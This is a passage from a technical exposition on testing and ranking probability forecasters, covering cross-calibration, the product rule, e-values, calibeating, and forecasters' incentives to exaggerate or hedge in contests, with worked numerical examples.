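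A and B must agree in advance on an equilibrium, which could be very hard to compute, but they don't need a shared list of random digits. This argument therefore differs from Proposition 4 in Type I error, not in its assumption about coordination. The ordinary cross-calibration test always passes an informed forecaster, and the recipe with $p\approx0.634$ shows how two uninformed forecasters can exploit that on an endless record. The strict test can't be exploited this way because it sometimes fails an informed forecaster.

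| Test | Can an informed forecaster fail? | Two uninformed forecasters with separate draws | With shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-calibration | With probability zero | Can both pass on every sequence | Can both pass on every sequence |
| Strict cross-calibration | Yes, if a frequency has a limit on a boundary | Can both pass only on a category one set of sequences | Never fail through disagreement, but can fail on a boundary |
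| Product rule | Can lose to a rival who is nearly right | One leads unless they tie | Tie if they always agree |

The verdict the tester wants also matters. Two forecasters can both pass cross-calibration, but they can't both lead under the product rule. The four-player argument doesn't apply to the product rule, because that rule doesn't guarantee an informed forecaster a 95% chance of winning against every rival, as the example of the bold copier showed.

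The fixed record length also matters, because Proposition 4 concerns a record that never ends. On such a record, the strict test can treat a frequency of exactly 40% differently from one just below it, but a tester with 100 days must allow a margin for chance. If that margin is wide enough to pass informed forecasters 95% of the time under every law and beside every rival, the four-player argument applies. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* proves a parallel result for a lone forecaster who submits a complete theory. Even if a test eventually exposes such a forecaster on an endless record, the forecaster can delay rejection by any number of days chosen in advance.

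A tester can set a deadline by ruling out some laws beforehand. In an example from the same paper, the tester excludes only the theories close to one particular theory. No matter how an uninformed forecaster randomizes among theories, the forecaster is then likely to fail within a bounded time under at least one permitted law. As with the ban on chances near 50%, averaging the permitted laws can produce an excluded one. If the set of permitted laws contains every average of its members and all its limits, the forecaster can still delay rejection for as long as desired.

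### Paying uninformed forecasters to stay away

Feinberg and Stewart left open whether a tester could give uninformed forecasters a reason not to collude. Barreras and Riascos address incentives with a contract that each forecaster may accept or decline. It pays the rival's squared error minus the forecaster's own, plus a small bonus. The tester needs only one day's outcome and does not need to know that any forecaster is informed.

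Suppose an uninformed forecaster thinks that the chance of rain is either 30% or 70%, and the bonus is 3 cents on a scale where the largest squared error costs a dollar. The safest forecast is 50%. If the rival turns out to be informed, the forecaster's squared error will be larger than the rival's by 0.04 on average, so the expected payment is

$$0.03-0.04=-0.01,$$

or a loss of one cent. Any other forecast would be further from either 30% or 70%, and randomizing would not improve the worst case. An informed forecaster, by contrast, expects at least 3 cents whatever the rival says. If forecasters judge the contract by its worst case, informed ones accept and uninformed ones decline.

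The bonus has to be small, in this example at most 4 cents, which is a quarter of the squared distance between 30% and 70%. Barreras and Riascos set it at half the squared distance in their proof, which is too much because the uninformed forecaster would then expect to gain 4 cents even in the worst case. The contract works with the smaller bonus.

The contract also depends on the uninformed forecaster's fear that the rival might be informed. If two uninformed forecasters know about each other and agree to say 50%, their errors cancel and each collects 3 cents for certain. Barreras and Riascos acknowledge that identical forecasts defeat the contract, so it deters a lone uninformed forecaster better than a group that coordinates.

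### When exactly one forecaster survives

Suppose a tester runs the ordinary cross-calibration test and only B passes. An informed forecaster passes with probability one, so the tester can rule out all the others. But B may know nothing about the weather either. Suppose A tosses a coin each day and forecasts a 20–40% chance of rain on heads and 60–80% on tails. The coin is unrelated to the weather, so in the long run it rains equally often after heads and tails, and A must fail. B knows A's strategy, so B can use the recipe for a known rival and pass on every weather sequence.

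How much the result should raise the tester's opinion of B depends on what the tester thought beforehand. Say the tester gave a 10% probability that B was informed, 30% that B was uninformed but able to manipulate the test, and 60% that B was uninformed and certain to fail. After B passes, the probability that B is informed is

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.30}=25\%.$$

The test has eliminated the clumsy pretenders, but the odds that a forecaster is informed rather than a skilful pretender are still 1 to 3. A longer record of the same kind would not change those odds.

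If the tester has separate evidence that someone in the group is informed, B must be that person, because an informed forecaster would have passed the ordinary test. This inference can be wrong with the strict test, because when the chance of rain approaches 20% from below, the only forecaster to pass can be the rival who was wrong every day.

A tester without such evidence could test B again alongside new forecasters whose strategies B does not know. An informed B would still pass with probability one. An uninformed B's guarantee of passing depended on knowing the other forecasters' strategies, so B would lose it unless B could learn the new strategies or arrange to share random numbers with the new forecasters.

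## Running the comparison on a limited number of outcomes

A tester with 100 or 1,000 resolved questions can't wait for long-run frequencies to settle, so luck decides some comparisons. The 2019 World Series, a baseball final between the Washington Nationals and the Houston Astros, is an extreme case with only seven games. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) lists the chances that several forecasters gave the Nationals before each game. They include the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight, the betting odds, and an imaginary fan who always puts the Nationals' chances between 60% and 80%. The Nationals won four games, which gives the fan a Brier score of 0.274, better than the odds (0.295) and FiveThirtyEight (0.302). The fan also beats both under the product rule. A forecaster who said 50% before every game would have beaten all three, with a Brier score of 0.25.

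### How many questions a comparison needs

For the product rule, the risk of a wrong winner is easy to calculate if the questions are independent. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, A says 70% and B says 50%. After 100 questions, A leads if at least 61 of the events have happened. There is a 2.1% chance of 60 or fewer, which would put B ahead. If the true chance and A's forecast are both 60%, A needs at least 56 events, and the chance that B leads is 17.9%. (A normal approximation puts it at about 16%, because it ignores the fact that events come in whole numbers.)

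| True chance and A's forecast (B says 50%) | Chance that B leads after 100 questions | Questions for a 5% risk | Questions for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 60 | 120 |
| 60% | 18% | 260 | 530 |
| 55% | 31% | 1,080 | 2,150 |
| 52% | 46% | 6,800 | 13,500 |

The last two columns are approximate. A contest with 100 questions can separate forecasters who differ by 20 points, but if they differ by only two points, it picks out the better one little more often than chance.

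The tester can use fewer questions by stopping when one forecaster leads by 20 to 1. If one forecaster is informed, this rule picks the other at most 5% of the time. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) proves that the average number of questions needed is close to the logarithm of the required ratio divided by the average gain per question. For forecasts of 60% and 50%, that is $\ln 20/0.0201$, or about 149 questions, compared with 260 for a fixed-length contest with the same 5% risk. Some contests will run much longer than 149, so a tester with a firm deadline may prefer the fixed length.

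### Too many profiles for the data

Cross-calibration needs far more data, because it requires a reliable frequency for every forecast profile. With $n$ intervals and $M$ forecasters there are $n^M$ profiles. Five intervals and two forecasters give 25, while ten intervals and four forecasters give 10,000.

In the smaller case, 1,000 questions are spread evenly across 25 profiles, so each profile has 40. If the true chance in one profile is 70% and an informed forecaster has correctly given the interval 60–80%, the observed frequency will still fall outside that interval about 12% of the time. If all 25 profiles were like this one, the informed forecaster would have a 96% chance of failing in at least one profile.

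The tester therefore has to allow a margin for chance. To keep the overall risk of wrongly failing the informed forecaster (a Type I error) near 5%, the tester can accept only about a 0.2% risk in each profile. This margin also protects a rival who names 40–60% in the same profile. That rival fails only if the event happens at least 34 times out of 40, which has a probability of about 2% when the true chance is 70%.

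With 10,000 profiles and 1,000 questions, most profiles never occur, and many of the rest occur only once, so their observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. The tester would need at least a million questions to get 100 in every profile. Real forecasters tend to agree, so their forecasts fall into fewer profiles, but the tester can only tell them apart using the profiles where they disagree. The tester can reduce the number of profiles by using wider intervals or comparing two forecasters at a time, or can fit a regression instead of sorting questions into profiles.

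### Cross-calibration by regression

Strähl and Ziegel's 2017 version of cross-calibration uses regression and also covers forecasts of quantities such as inflation. For a quantity, the forecaster announces a probability distribution, and the tester records how much probability the forecaster had placed below the value that occurred. If the forecaster gave a 30% chance to inflation below 2%, and inflation was exactly 2%, the tester records 0.3. Statisticians call this number the probability integral transform, or PIT. A calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of outcomes fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution.

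A is cross-calibrated with respect to a group of forecasters if A's PIT values spread evenly whatever that group forecasts and whatever has happened before. A is cross-ideal if A announces the distribution that someone with all the forecasters' information would announce. For yes-or-no events, Strähl and Ziegel prove that the two properties coincide. Both then mean that

$$\Pr(\text{rain}\mid p_1,\dots,p_k)=p_1,$$

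where $p_1$ is A's forecast and the others are $p_2,\dots,p_k$. In other words, someone who has read every forecast should still put the chance of rain where A puts it. This is Feinberg and Stewart's criterion with exact probabilities instead of intervals.

For quantities, the group has to include A. Strähl and Ziegel show why with a forecaster who knows the right centre of the distribution but reports an average of the correct distribution and a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. The errors cancel, so this forecaster's PIT values spread evenly, even beside a perfect forecaster. They stop doing so once the tester takes into account the direction of the shift.

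Their first test works one level at a time. At the 10% level, for instance, the outcome should fall below A's 10% mark a tenth of the time, whether the other forecasters' 10% marks are high or low. The tester fits a logistic regression for each level $z$,

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{outcome below A's } z\text{ mark})=\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i\,q_i(z),$$

where $q_i(z)$ is forecaster $i$'s own mark. If A is cross-calibrated, every $\beta_i$ is zero and $\beta_0=\operatorname{logit}(z)$. A simulation then corrects for having tested many levels. In the second test, the tester converts A's PIT values to a normal scale and regresses them on the means and spreads that the forecasters announced. All the coefficients should be zero, and what remains should have a standard normal distribution.

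With four forecasters, the first regression estimates five coefficients per level instead of 10,000 frequencies. However, a regression can detect only the kinds of error that its equation can express.

In one of their simulations, Strähl and Ziegel gave the tests 50 outcomes and set them to reject a cross-calibrated forecaster 5% of the time. The first test rejected a forecaster who always announced the long-run distribution about 5% of the time when it used only that forecaster's forecasts, and 99.7% of the time when it also used a perfect forecaster's. For the blurred forecaster, adding the perfect forecaster's forecasts raised the first test's rejection rate from 17% to 64%. The second test rejected the blurred forecaster 73% of the time.

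In another simulation, the two forecasters expected the same average outcome, but only one knew how uncertain each outcome was. The first test rejected the less informed forecaster 14% of the time with 50 outcomes and 46% with 200. The regression part of the second test rejected it 11% of the time with 200 outcomes and only 12% with 5,000. More data hardly helped because a wrong spread doesn't change the average PIT value, and a linear regression detects shifts in that average.

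They then compared the Bank of England's one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts with those of an autoregression, a simple model that predicts inflation from its value in the previous quarter. The comparison covered 45 quarters for each of two inflation measures, RPIX from 1993 to 2004 and CPI from 2004 to 2015. The table gives the p-values from the second test. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed if the forecaster has the property being tested.

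| Forecast and test | RPIX | CPI |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, ordinary calibration | 0.676 | 0.020 |
| Bank of England, given its own forecasts | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Autoregression, ordinary calibration | 0.070 | 0.084 |
| Autoregression, given the Bank's forecasts | 0.195 | Below 0.001 |

There is no row for the Bank given the autoregression's forecasts, because those come entirely from past inflation, which the tests already take into account. The first test also rejected the autoregression's ordinary calibration on both measures, so each forecast failed at least one test on each measure. Strähl and Ziegel preferred the Bank for RPIX, where it failed only for very low inflation outcomes. For CPI, they thought the autoregression described the lower part of the range better and suggested that the Bank might draw on it. The tests found faults in both forecasts with 45 quarters of data,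 but that was not enough to show which was better overall.

### Ranking forecasters by what they know

Suppose forecaster A knows everything that forecaster B knows and more, and both use their knowledge correctly. Then A passes when tested alongside B, and B fails if A's extra knowledge matters. In a chain of such forecasters, each passes alongside those who know less and fails alongside those who know more, so the test ranks them by how much they know.

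Proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to someone who reports what they believe, rank the chain in the same order. Strähl and Ziegel split B's expected disadvantage into two parts. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event,

$$\text{B's score}-\text{A's score}=E\bigl[(p_A-g_B)^2\bigr]+E\bigl[(p_B-g_B)^2\bigr],$$

where $g_B$ is the chance of the event given only B's forecast. The first part is what B loses by knowing less, and the second is what B loses through poor calibration. Take the earlier example in which only A can tell the 70% days from the equally common 30% days. If B always says 50%, the first part is 0.04 and the second is zero. If B always says 60%, the second becomes 0.01.

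If two forecasters know different things, it may not be possible to rank one above the other. Suppose two fair coins decide each day's chance of rain, which is 90% for two heads, 50% for one and 10% for none. Forecaster A sees only the first coin, and forecaster B sees only the second. Each correctly forecasts a 70% chance of rain after seeing heads and 30% after seeing tails, so each is calibrated when tested alone.

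| A says | B says | Share of days | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 25% | 90% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 25% | 10% |

Both forecasters are wrong in every profile and both fail, though each knows something the other does not. A tester who dismissed them for failing would lose information that could be used to make a better forecast than either of theirs.

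A failed test also doesn't show whether the forecaster lacked information or misused it. The blurred forecaster, for example, had the right centre. Strähl and Ziegel therefore recommend testing in both directions before concluding that one forecaster has more information.

### Looking at the results more than once

Many testers check the scores as they come in and stop when the difference looks convincing. Each check is another chance for luck to produce a false result, and an ordinary significance test doesn't allow for this. A simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) applied a standard test at the 5% level to a fair coin after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. The test wrongly rejected fairness at least once in 16.5% of the trials. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, found a similar problem when comparing the Brier scores of two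 equally good forecasters. Three early checks in a test of 600 forecasts raised the error rate from 5% to 12%.

The tester can avoid this by betting one dollar against a hypothesis such as "B's forecasts are at least as good as A's", just as the sceptic bet against each forecaster. If the hypothesis is true, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the tester can check every day and stop at any time. Statisticians call this amount an e-value, with "e" for expectation. In the coin simulation, such a test rejected fairness in 3.1% of the trials.

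Suppose again that A says 70% every day and B says 50%. B has the better expected Brier score if the chance of rain is below the midpoint, 60%, and A has the better one if it is above. To test the hypothesis that B is at least as good, the tester can bet as if the chance were 65%, between the midpoint and A's forecast. Henzi and Ziegel's formula then multiplies the money by 0.65/0.60 on a wet day and by 0.35/0.40 on a dry one. If the chance is exactly 60%, the average multiplier is

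$$0.6\cdot\frac{0.65}{0.60}+0.4\cdot\frac{0.35}{0.40}=1.$$

After 100 days, 70 of them wet, the tester has 4.94 dollars, which is only modest evidence for A. After 200 days, 140 of them wet, the tester has about 24 dollars and can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level.

Under the product rule, A would already lead by about 3,700 to 1 after the first 100 days. The figures differ so much because they measure evidence against different claims. The product rule tests A's forecast against the claim that B's 50% is correct. Henzi and Ziegel show that, if the tester takes A's forecast as the alternative, the likelihood ratio is also the fastest-growing bet against the claim that B is at least as good as A under every proper scoring rule. That claim is false if the true chance is even slightly above 50%, so it is much easier to refute than the claim about the Brier score. A tester should therefore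 say which claim the odds are against.

When the forecasts vary, the choice of hypothesis also matters. Henzi and Ziegel test whether B is at least as good as A on every occasion, so a rejection shows only that A was better at some point. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on Sundays and much worse on the other six days. With enough data, the test would rightly reject the claim that the rival is always at least as good, and a careless reader might then pick the forecaster who is worse overall.

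Choe and Ramdas instead estimate the average difference in scores so far. Their method gives an interval after every outcome, and with a probability of at least 95%, every interval contains the true average difference up to that point. It works for any bounded score and does not assume that the process is stable. They applied it to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The betting odds beat FiveThirtyEight by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 on the Brier score. The e-value of 2,979 is very strong evidence of a difference, but the difference is tiny. Even someone who said 50% before every game would have trailed the odds by only 0.007 to 0.011.

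An average can also change direction. In a comparison of two statistical methods for forecasting rain at Brussels airport, one had a clear lead by 2012, lost it in late 2012 and regained it in 2016. Choe and Ramdas stress that their intervals describe past performance, and that drawing conclusions about the future requires assuming it will resemble the past.

The same kind of betting can test one forecaster's calibration. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, bet against the hypothesis that the PIT values are spread evenly, using past values to learn which way to bet. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied the method to models of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple models were mostly well calibrated. Bayesian vector autoregressions,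 which are more elaborate, were overconfident, and their failures clustered around the financial crisis in the United States and the rise in euro-area inflation after the pandemic. A test run once at the end can miss such episodes, because forecasts that are too low in one period can cancel forecasts that are too high in another. Errors can cancel in the same way in the frequencies of a cross-calibration test.

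Allowing the tester to stop at any time makes a test less likely to detect real differences. Henzi and Ziegel's test missed them more often than a standard test of fixed length did. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) points out that methods designed for a set schedule can be more powerful if the tester can fix the dates of the looks beforehand. A contest with quarterly results could use those methods, but a public leaderboard that anyone can check at any time needs a test that remains valid whenever someone looks.

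### Beating a forecaster by correcting their numbers

Even a real and lasting advantage in score doesn't prove that the winner knows more about the world. Foster and Hart (2022) show in *Calibeating* how someone who knows nothing about the weather can outscore a forecaster who knows something about it.

They use the split of the Brier score into refinement and calibration. Put all the days with the same forecast in one bin. If $c_s$ is the forecast on day $s$, $a_s$ is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, and $\bar a(c_s)$ is the frequency of rain in that day's bin, then

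$$\underbrace{\frac1t\sum_s(a_s-c_s)^2}_{\text{Brier score}}=\underbrace{\frac1t\sum_s\bigl(a_s-\bar a(c_s)\bigr)^2}_{\text{refinement}}+\underbrace{\frac1t\sum_s\bigl(\bar a(c_s)-c_s\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration}}.$$

The refinement part measures how mixed the weather is within the bins. Lower is better for both refinement and calibration. Changing the numbers on the bins affects only calibration, so refinement reflects what the forecaster knows about which days are alike.

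In the example with equally many 70% and 30% days, suppose an expert can tell the two kinds apart but is overconfident and forecasts 90% and 10%. The long-run scores are as follows.

| Forecaster | Refinement | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, who says 90% or 10% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Someone who corrects the expert's forecasts to 70% and 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

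The expert looks no better than someone who knows nothing when judged only by the Brier score. The third forecaster uses only the expert's sorting and beats them both.

With hindsight this correction is trivial, but Foster and Hart prove that it also works day by day. The copier waits for the expert's forecast, looks up the earlier days on which the expert gave the same number, and announces the frequency of rain on those days. In the example, the copier's expected Brier score after 100 days is already about 0.23. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", because the copier beats the expert by the expert's calibration score. If the expert can use $m$ different numbers, the copier's Brier score after $t$ days exceeds the expert's refinement score by at most

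$$\frac{m(\ln t+1)}{t},$$

whatever the weather does and however the expert forecasts. With the eleven numbers 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100%, this limit is 0.011 after 10,000 days. After 1,000 days it is 0.087, which may be more than the copier stands to gain, although the actual excess is often much smaller than the limit.

A copier can also use several experts at once by announcing how often it has rained on past days with the same forecast profile. In the example with two coins, A and B each have a Brier score of 0.21, while the copier's score approaches 0.17. Without seeing either coin, the copier eventually makes forecasts that neither expert could have made. Adding experts multiplies the number of profiles, which is a problem for the copier too. With four experts and ten numbers each, $m$ is 10,000, and the guaranteed excess takes about 18 million days to fall to 0.01. Foster and Hart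 give a more complicated procedure with a smaller excess.

A lower Brier score may come from better knowledge or from better-chosen numbers, and a tester can calculate the score's refinement and calibration parts to see which. Refinement is the better guide to knowledge, but only if forecasters must choose from a short list of numbers. Otherwise, a forecaster who never repeated a number would have a separate bin for every day and a perfect refinement score of zero, regardless of what they knew.

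Even refinement can't show where a forecaster's knowledge came from. In the example with a single expert, the copier's 70% and 30% sort the days exactly as the expert's 90% and 10% do, so the two have the same refinement. Only the order of the announcements reveals that one depends on the other. The copier must see today's forecast before replying, so making both announce at the same time prevents this kind of copying, though the copier can still copy earlier forecasts.

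The copier's win is good news for someone who just wants good forecasts, because anyone can improve the forecasts of an expert with a poor sense of scale in this way. But dismissing the expert and keeping the copier would be a mistake, because the copier would then have no forecasts to correct.

### Linked questions, skipped questions and late updates

The sample sizes above assume independent questions. Suppose that 100 questions fall into 20 groups of five, and that the questions in each group always resolve the same way, as five questions about one election might. There are then only 20 separate outcomes. If the true chance is 70% and the two forecasters say 70% and 50%, the risk of picking the wrong winner rises from 2% to 23%.

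Links between questions can also break the guarantee behind the product rule. Suppose five questions share one outcome, which has a 50% chance of being yes, and the forecasters must answer all five at once. An informed forecaster says 50% each time and a rival says 90%. If the answer is yes, the rival leads by $1.8^5$, or about 19 to 1. By the gambler's argument, a lead this large over an informed forecaster should have at most a 5.3% chance of occurring, but here it has a 50% chance because the product counts one lucky guess five times. If the questions resolved one at a time, the guarantee would hold, because the informed forecaster could change to 100% or 0% after the first. When they resolve together, the tester can ask for the probability of each combination of answers, or count the whole group as one question.

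Forecasts that overlap in time are linked in a similar way. A forecast made in January for inflation twelve months ahead and one made in February share most of the same future. Henzi and Ziegel therefore divide the forecasts into twelve series, one for each calendar month, bet on each series separately and average the results. The average is a valid e-value, but the simple rule of stopping at a fixed amount no longer works. For calibration tests, Grob and colleagues use a stricter rule, which requires the average of the highest amounts that the series have reached to pass the usual threshold multiplied by $e\ln h$, where $h$ is the number of months ahead and $e\approx2.718$. For twelve months, a threshold of 100 dollars becomes about 675.

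Forecasters who answer different questions cannot be compared by their raw scores. An informed forecaster who answers only questions with a 50% chance expects a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 80% on events that have a 95% chance expects 0.07, despite being off by 15 percentage points every time. The simplest remedy is to compare two forecasters only on questions that both answered. Under the product rule, this means leaving both products unchanged on all other questions.

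The choice of questions must not depend on the outcomes. A tester who looks back only at disasters that happened will favour whoever predicted disaster most often. In Henzi and Ziegel's method, the tester may restrict the comparison to questions picked by a rule that uses only what is known when the forecasts are made. For heavy rain, they used only the days when at least one method gave it a 50% chance or more. Forecasters can also limit the comparison by skipping questions on which they expect to do badly. A win then applies only to the kind of question that both chose to answer. To compare them on a wider range of questions, the tester has to require an answer to every question or announce in advance a default forecast for any that are skipped.

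A forecaster who updates later can seem more knowledgeable just because of the timing. Suppose A has to forecast on Monday, when each event has a 50% chance. By Friday, news has moved the chance to 90% or 10%, and B forecasts that number. A's forecast was exactly right for Monday, but B's lead reaches 100 to 1 in about 13 questions, as it did when B's rival could not see the hidden coins. Timing may also have affected the baseball comparison, since closing odds can reflect news that arrives just before a game. A fair comparison uses each forecaster's most recent forecast as of the same moment. That moment has to come before anyone can know the outcome, which may be well before the official resolution.

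Some contests score every forecaster's current forecast each day until the question closes. This rewards people who react quickly to news, which may be what the organiser wants. But if 100 questions are each open for 90 days, each forecaster gets 9,000 daily scores from only 100 outcomes. A tester who treats those scores as independent will be far too confident about who won.

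## How forecasters behave when the aim is to beat a rival

The tests described so far assume that an informed forecaster announces the true probabilities. A forecaster who cares only about finishing first may do better by announcing different ones. Suppose the chance of rain is 70%, an informed forecaster says 70% and a rival says 99%. If the contest lasts a single day, the rival wins under the product rule if it rains, so the rival has a 70% chance of winning.

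Over ten such days, the rival wins only about 3% of the time. Each wet day multiplies the rival's lead by 0.99/0.70, or about 1.41, but a dry day divides it by 30. Nine wet days multiply the lead by about 23, which doesn't make up for one dry day, so the rival needs ten wet days in a row. The chance of that is $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%. (With eleven days, ten wet ones just outweigh a dry one, and the rival's chance jumps to 11% before falling again.)

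Contests usually rank people by the Brier score, which penalizes overconfidence less because the penalty for one answer is never more than 1. Under that score, the rival can still win with one dry day in ten, and wins about 15% of the time.

### Why exaggeration can pay

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own scores. In the model, such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give a simple example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and the other believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks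 has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks her chance of winning rises to 80%.

Honesty can even make it impossible to win. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true chance of an event is 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses, although only her forecast is right. She would win half the time if she said 0% or 100%.

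If everyone reasons like this, the forecasts are a poor guide to anyone's beliefs. Suppose an event has either a 70% or a 30% chance of happening, and only one of two forecasters knows which. According to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024), in equilibrium the informed forecaster puts 100% on the more likely outcome, while the uninformed one picks 0% or 100% at random. The informed forecaster wins 60% of the time, but a tester would learn only whether the event's chance was above or below 50%, and only if they knew which forecaster was informed.

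Forecasters in real contests sometimes depart from their honest probabilities to improve their chance of winning a prize. In 2017, Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran a contest to predict the American college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, modelled both the games and the entries competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five prize. In an interview quoted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), Landgraf estimated that chance at 15% with honest probabilities and 25% with two optimised entries. Some of the gain may have come from having a second entry, and both figures rest on Landgraf's own model.

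Competition also affects what forecasters tell each other. On platforms that score people relative to the crowd, sharing a good argument helps rivals. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, suggest that this may be why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open came with blank comments. They also point out that someone could raise their relative score by making bad forecasts from fake accounts. Testers therefore need to know who is taking part for a comparison to be reliable.

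### Luck in a crowded contest

Even when everyone is honest, the winner of a large contest may not be one of its best forecasters. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. The forecasters' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, and each forecast was as likely to be too high as too low. In one-on-one comparisons, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with 20 points 92% of the time. But the winner of the whole contest most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate forecasters never won.

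To see why, suppose that all 100 events have a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and finishes with a total squared error of exactly 25. A rival who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected total of 26, with a standard deviation of 1, and has about a 14% chance of finishing below 25 and so beating the perfect forecaster. If 100 such rivals guess independently, the perfect forecaster has less than one chance in a million of coming first.

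The effect weakens when nobody is close to the truth. When typical errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters in the simulation won more often than worse ones, but the winner was still often not among the very best. Aldous also warns that the simulated errors were independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so one of them is less likely to get lucky on many questions.

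Some evidence suggests that results in real contests partly reflect skill. Aldous quotes research on a series of geopolitical tournaments whose top performers stayed accurate for two more years, which luck alone would not explain. However, the organisers had put these people into elite teams, so teamwork may have contributed to their later results.

None of the simulated forecasters was trying to game the contest, but their results show why exaggeration appeals to someone who is unlikely to win honestly. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score but makes the score more variable, and with many competitors only an unusually good score wins.

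### Why a leader may hold back

A forecaster who expects to win has the opposite motive, because moving closer to the rival's forecasts reduces the risk of losing. Suppose again that each event has a 70% or a 30% chance, that only the informed forecaster knows which, and that the rival always says 50%. An honest informed forecaster finishes ahead if the likelier outcome occurs on at least 61 of 100 questions and, as calculated earlier, has a 2.1% risk of falling short. Saying 60% and 40% instead lowers the threshold to 56 and the risk to 0.1%, but worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22.

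Monroe and colleagues call this hedging. They prove that forecasters in a contest like this one need not become even roughly honest, however many questions it includes. Many people had assumed that they would as the number of questions grew. As long as the uninformed rivals stay near 50%, a forecaster who moves halfway towards them wins on every sequence of outcomes where near-honest forecasts would win, and on some others.

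Hedging does little harm when a tester only wants to find the best forecaster, since it makes the right winner more likely, but it is a problem when the tester wants to use the probabilities. It would also confuse anyone who ran a cross-calibration test on the same forecasts, because a forecaster who says 55% when the chance is 70% will fail. An informed forecaster who only wants to pass that test has no reason to hedge or exaggerate, since honesty is enough to pass.

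Two evenly matched forecasters may report close to what they believe. If each is unsure how the other will do and sees their own chance of winning as roughly 20% to 80%, an extra point of score raises that chance by about the same amount wherever it comes from. Maximising the chance of winning is then nearly the same as maximising the expected score, which forecasters do by reporting honestly. Monroe and colleagues expect this to break down with three or more strong forecasters, because each must beat the best of the others and so has a reason to exaggerate again. They suggest that organisers reveal less on the leaderboard, since people who don't know they are far ahead or far behind have less reason to distort their forecasts.

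### Contests that reward honesty

The simplest remedy is to pay every forecaster according to a proper scoring rule. Organisers often prefer a single large prize because it attracts more attention and is easier to pay out. But Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest with one prize can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy only if it picks the winner partly by chance.

A contest that picks its winner without using chance can't always make the honest forecast strictly better than every other. If the rivals' forecasts are fixed and the only question is whether it will rain, each probability a forecaster might announce falls into one of four groups: it wins whatever happens, wins only if it rains, wins only if it stays dry, or never wins. There are infinitely many probabilities to choose from, so many fall into the same group and are equally good. More questions create more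 groups, but still a finite number, so the same argument applies.

Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a lottery called ELF. It adapts an idea from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who compared each forecaster's payment with the average payment to the others. Let $R_i$ be 1 minus forecaster $i$'s squared error. With $n$ forecasters and one question, forecaster $i$ wins the prize with probability

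$$\frac1n+\frac1n\left(R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\right).$$

A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so they can raise this probability only by raising their own expected score, which requires honest forecasts. In the opening example, the informed forecaster who says 70% wins this lottery 54% of the time against the rival who says 99%. If the better score always won, the informed forecaster would win 30% of the time. The rival wins the lottery 46% of the time and would have won it 50% of the time by saying 70%.

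With several questions, a version called I-ELF holds a separate lottery for each and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, and the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning slowly approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. If one forecaster says 70% every day and the other 99%, the organiser needs about 380 questions to reduce the risk of a wrong winner to 5%, compared with about 30 without lotteries.

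This problem gets worse with more forecasters. Suppose 100 forecasters all report complete certainty on every question, and one is always right while the other 99 are always wrong. The perfect forecaster wins each lottery with a probability of only 2%, against about 1% for each of the others. After 100 questions, the perfect forecaster has won two lotteries on average, but at least one of the others has usually won four or more.

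These lotteries also work only with a score that has a limit on how bad it can get. The logarithmic score has no such limit, so an organiser can't use such a lottery to make the product rule honest. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other strictly honest contest can consistently favour the forecaster with the better expected logarithmic score either.

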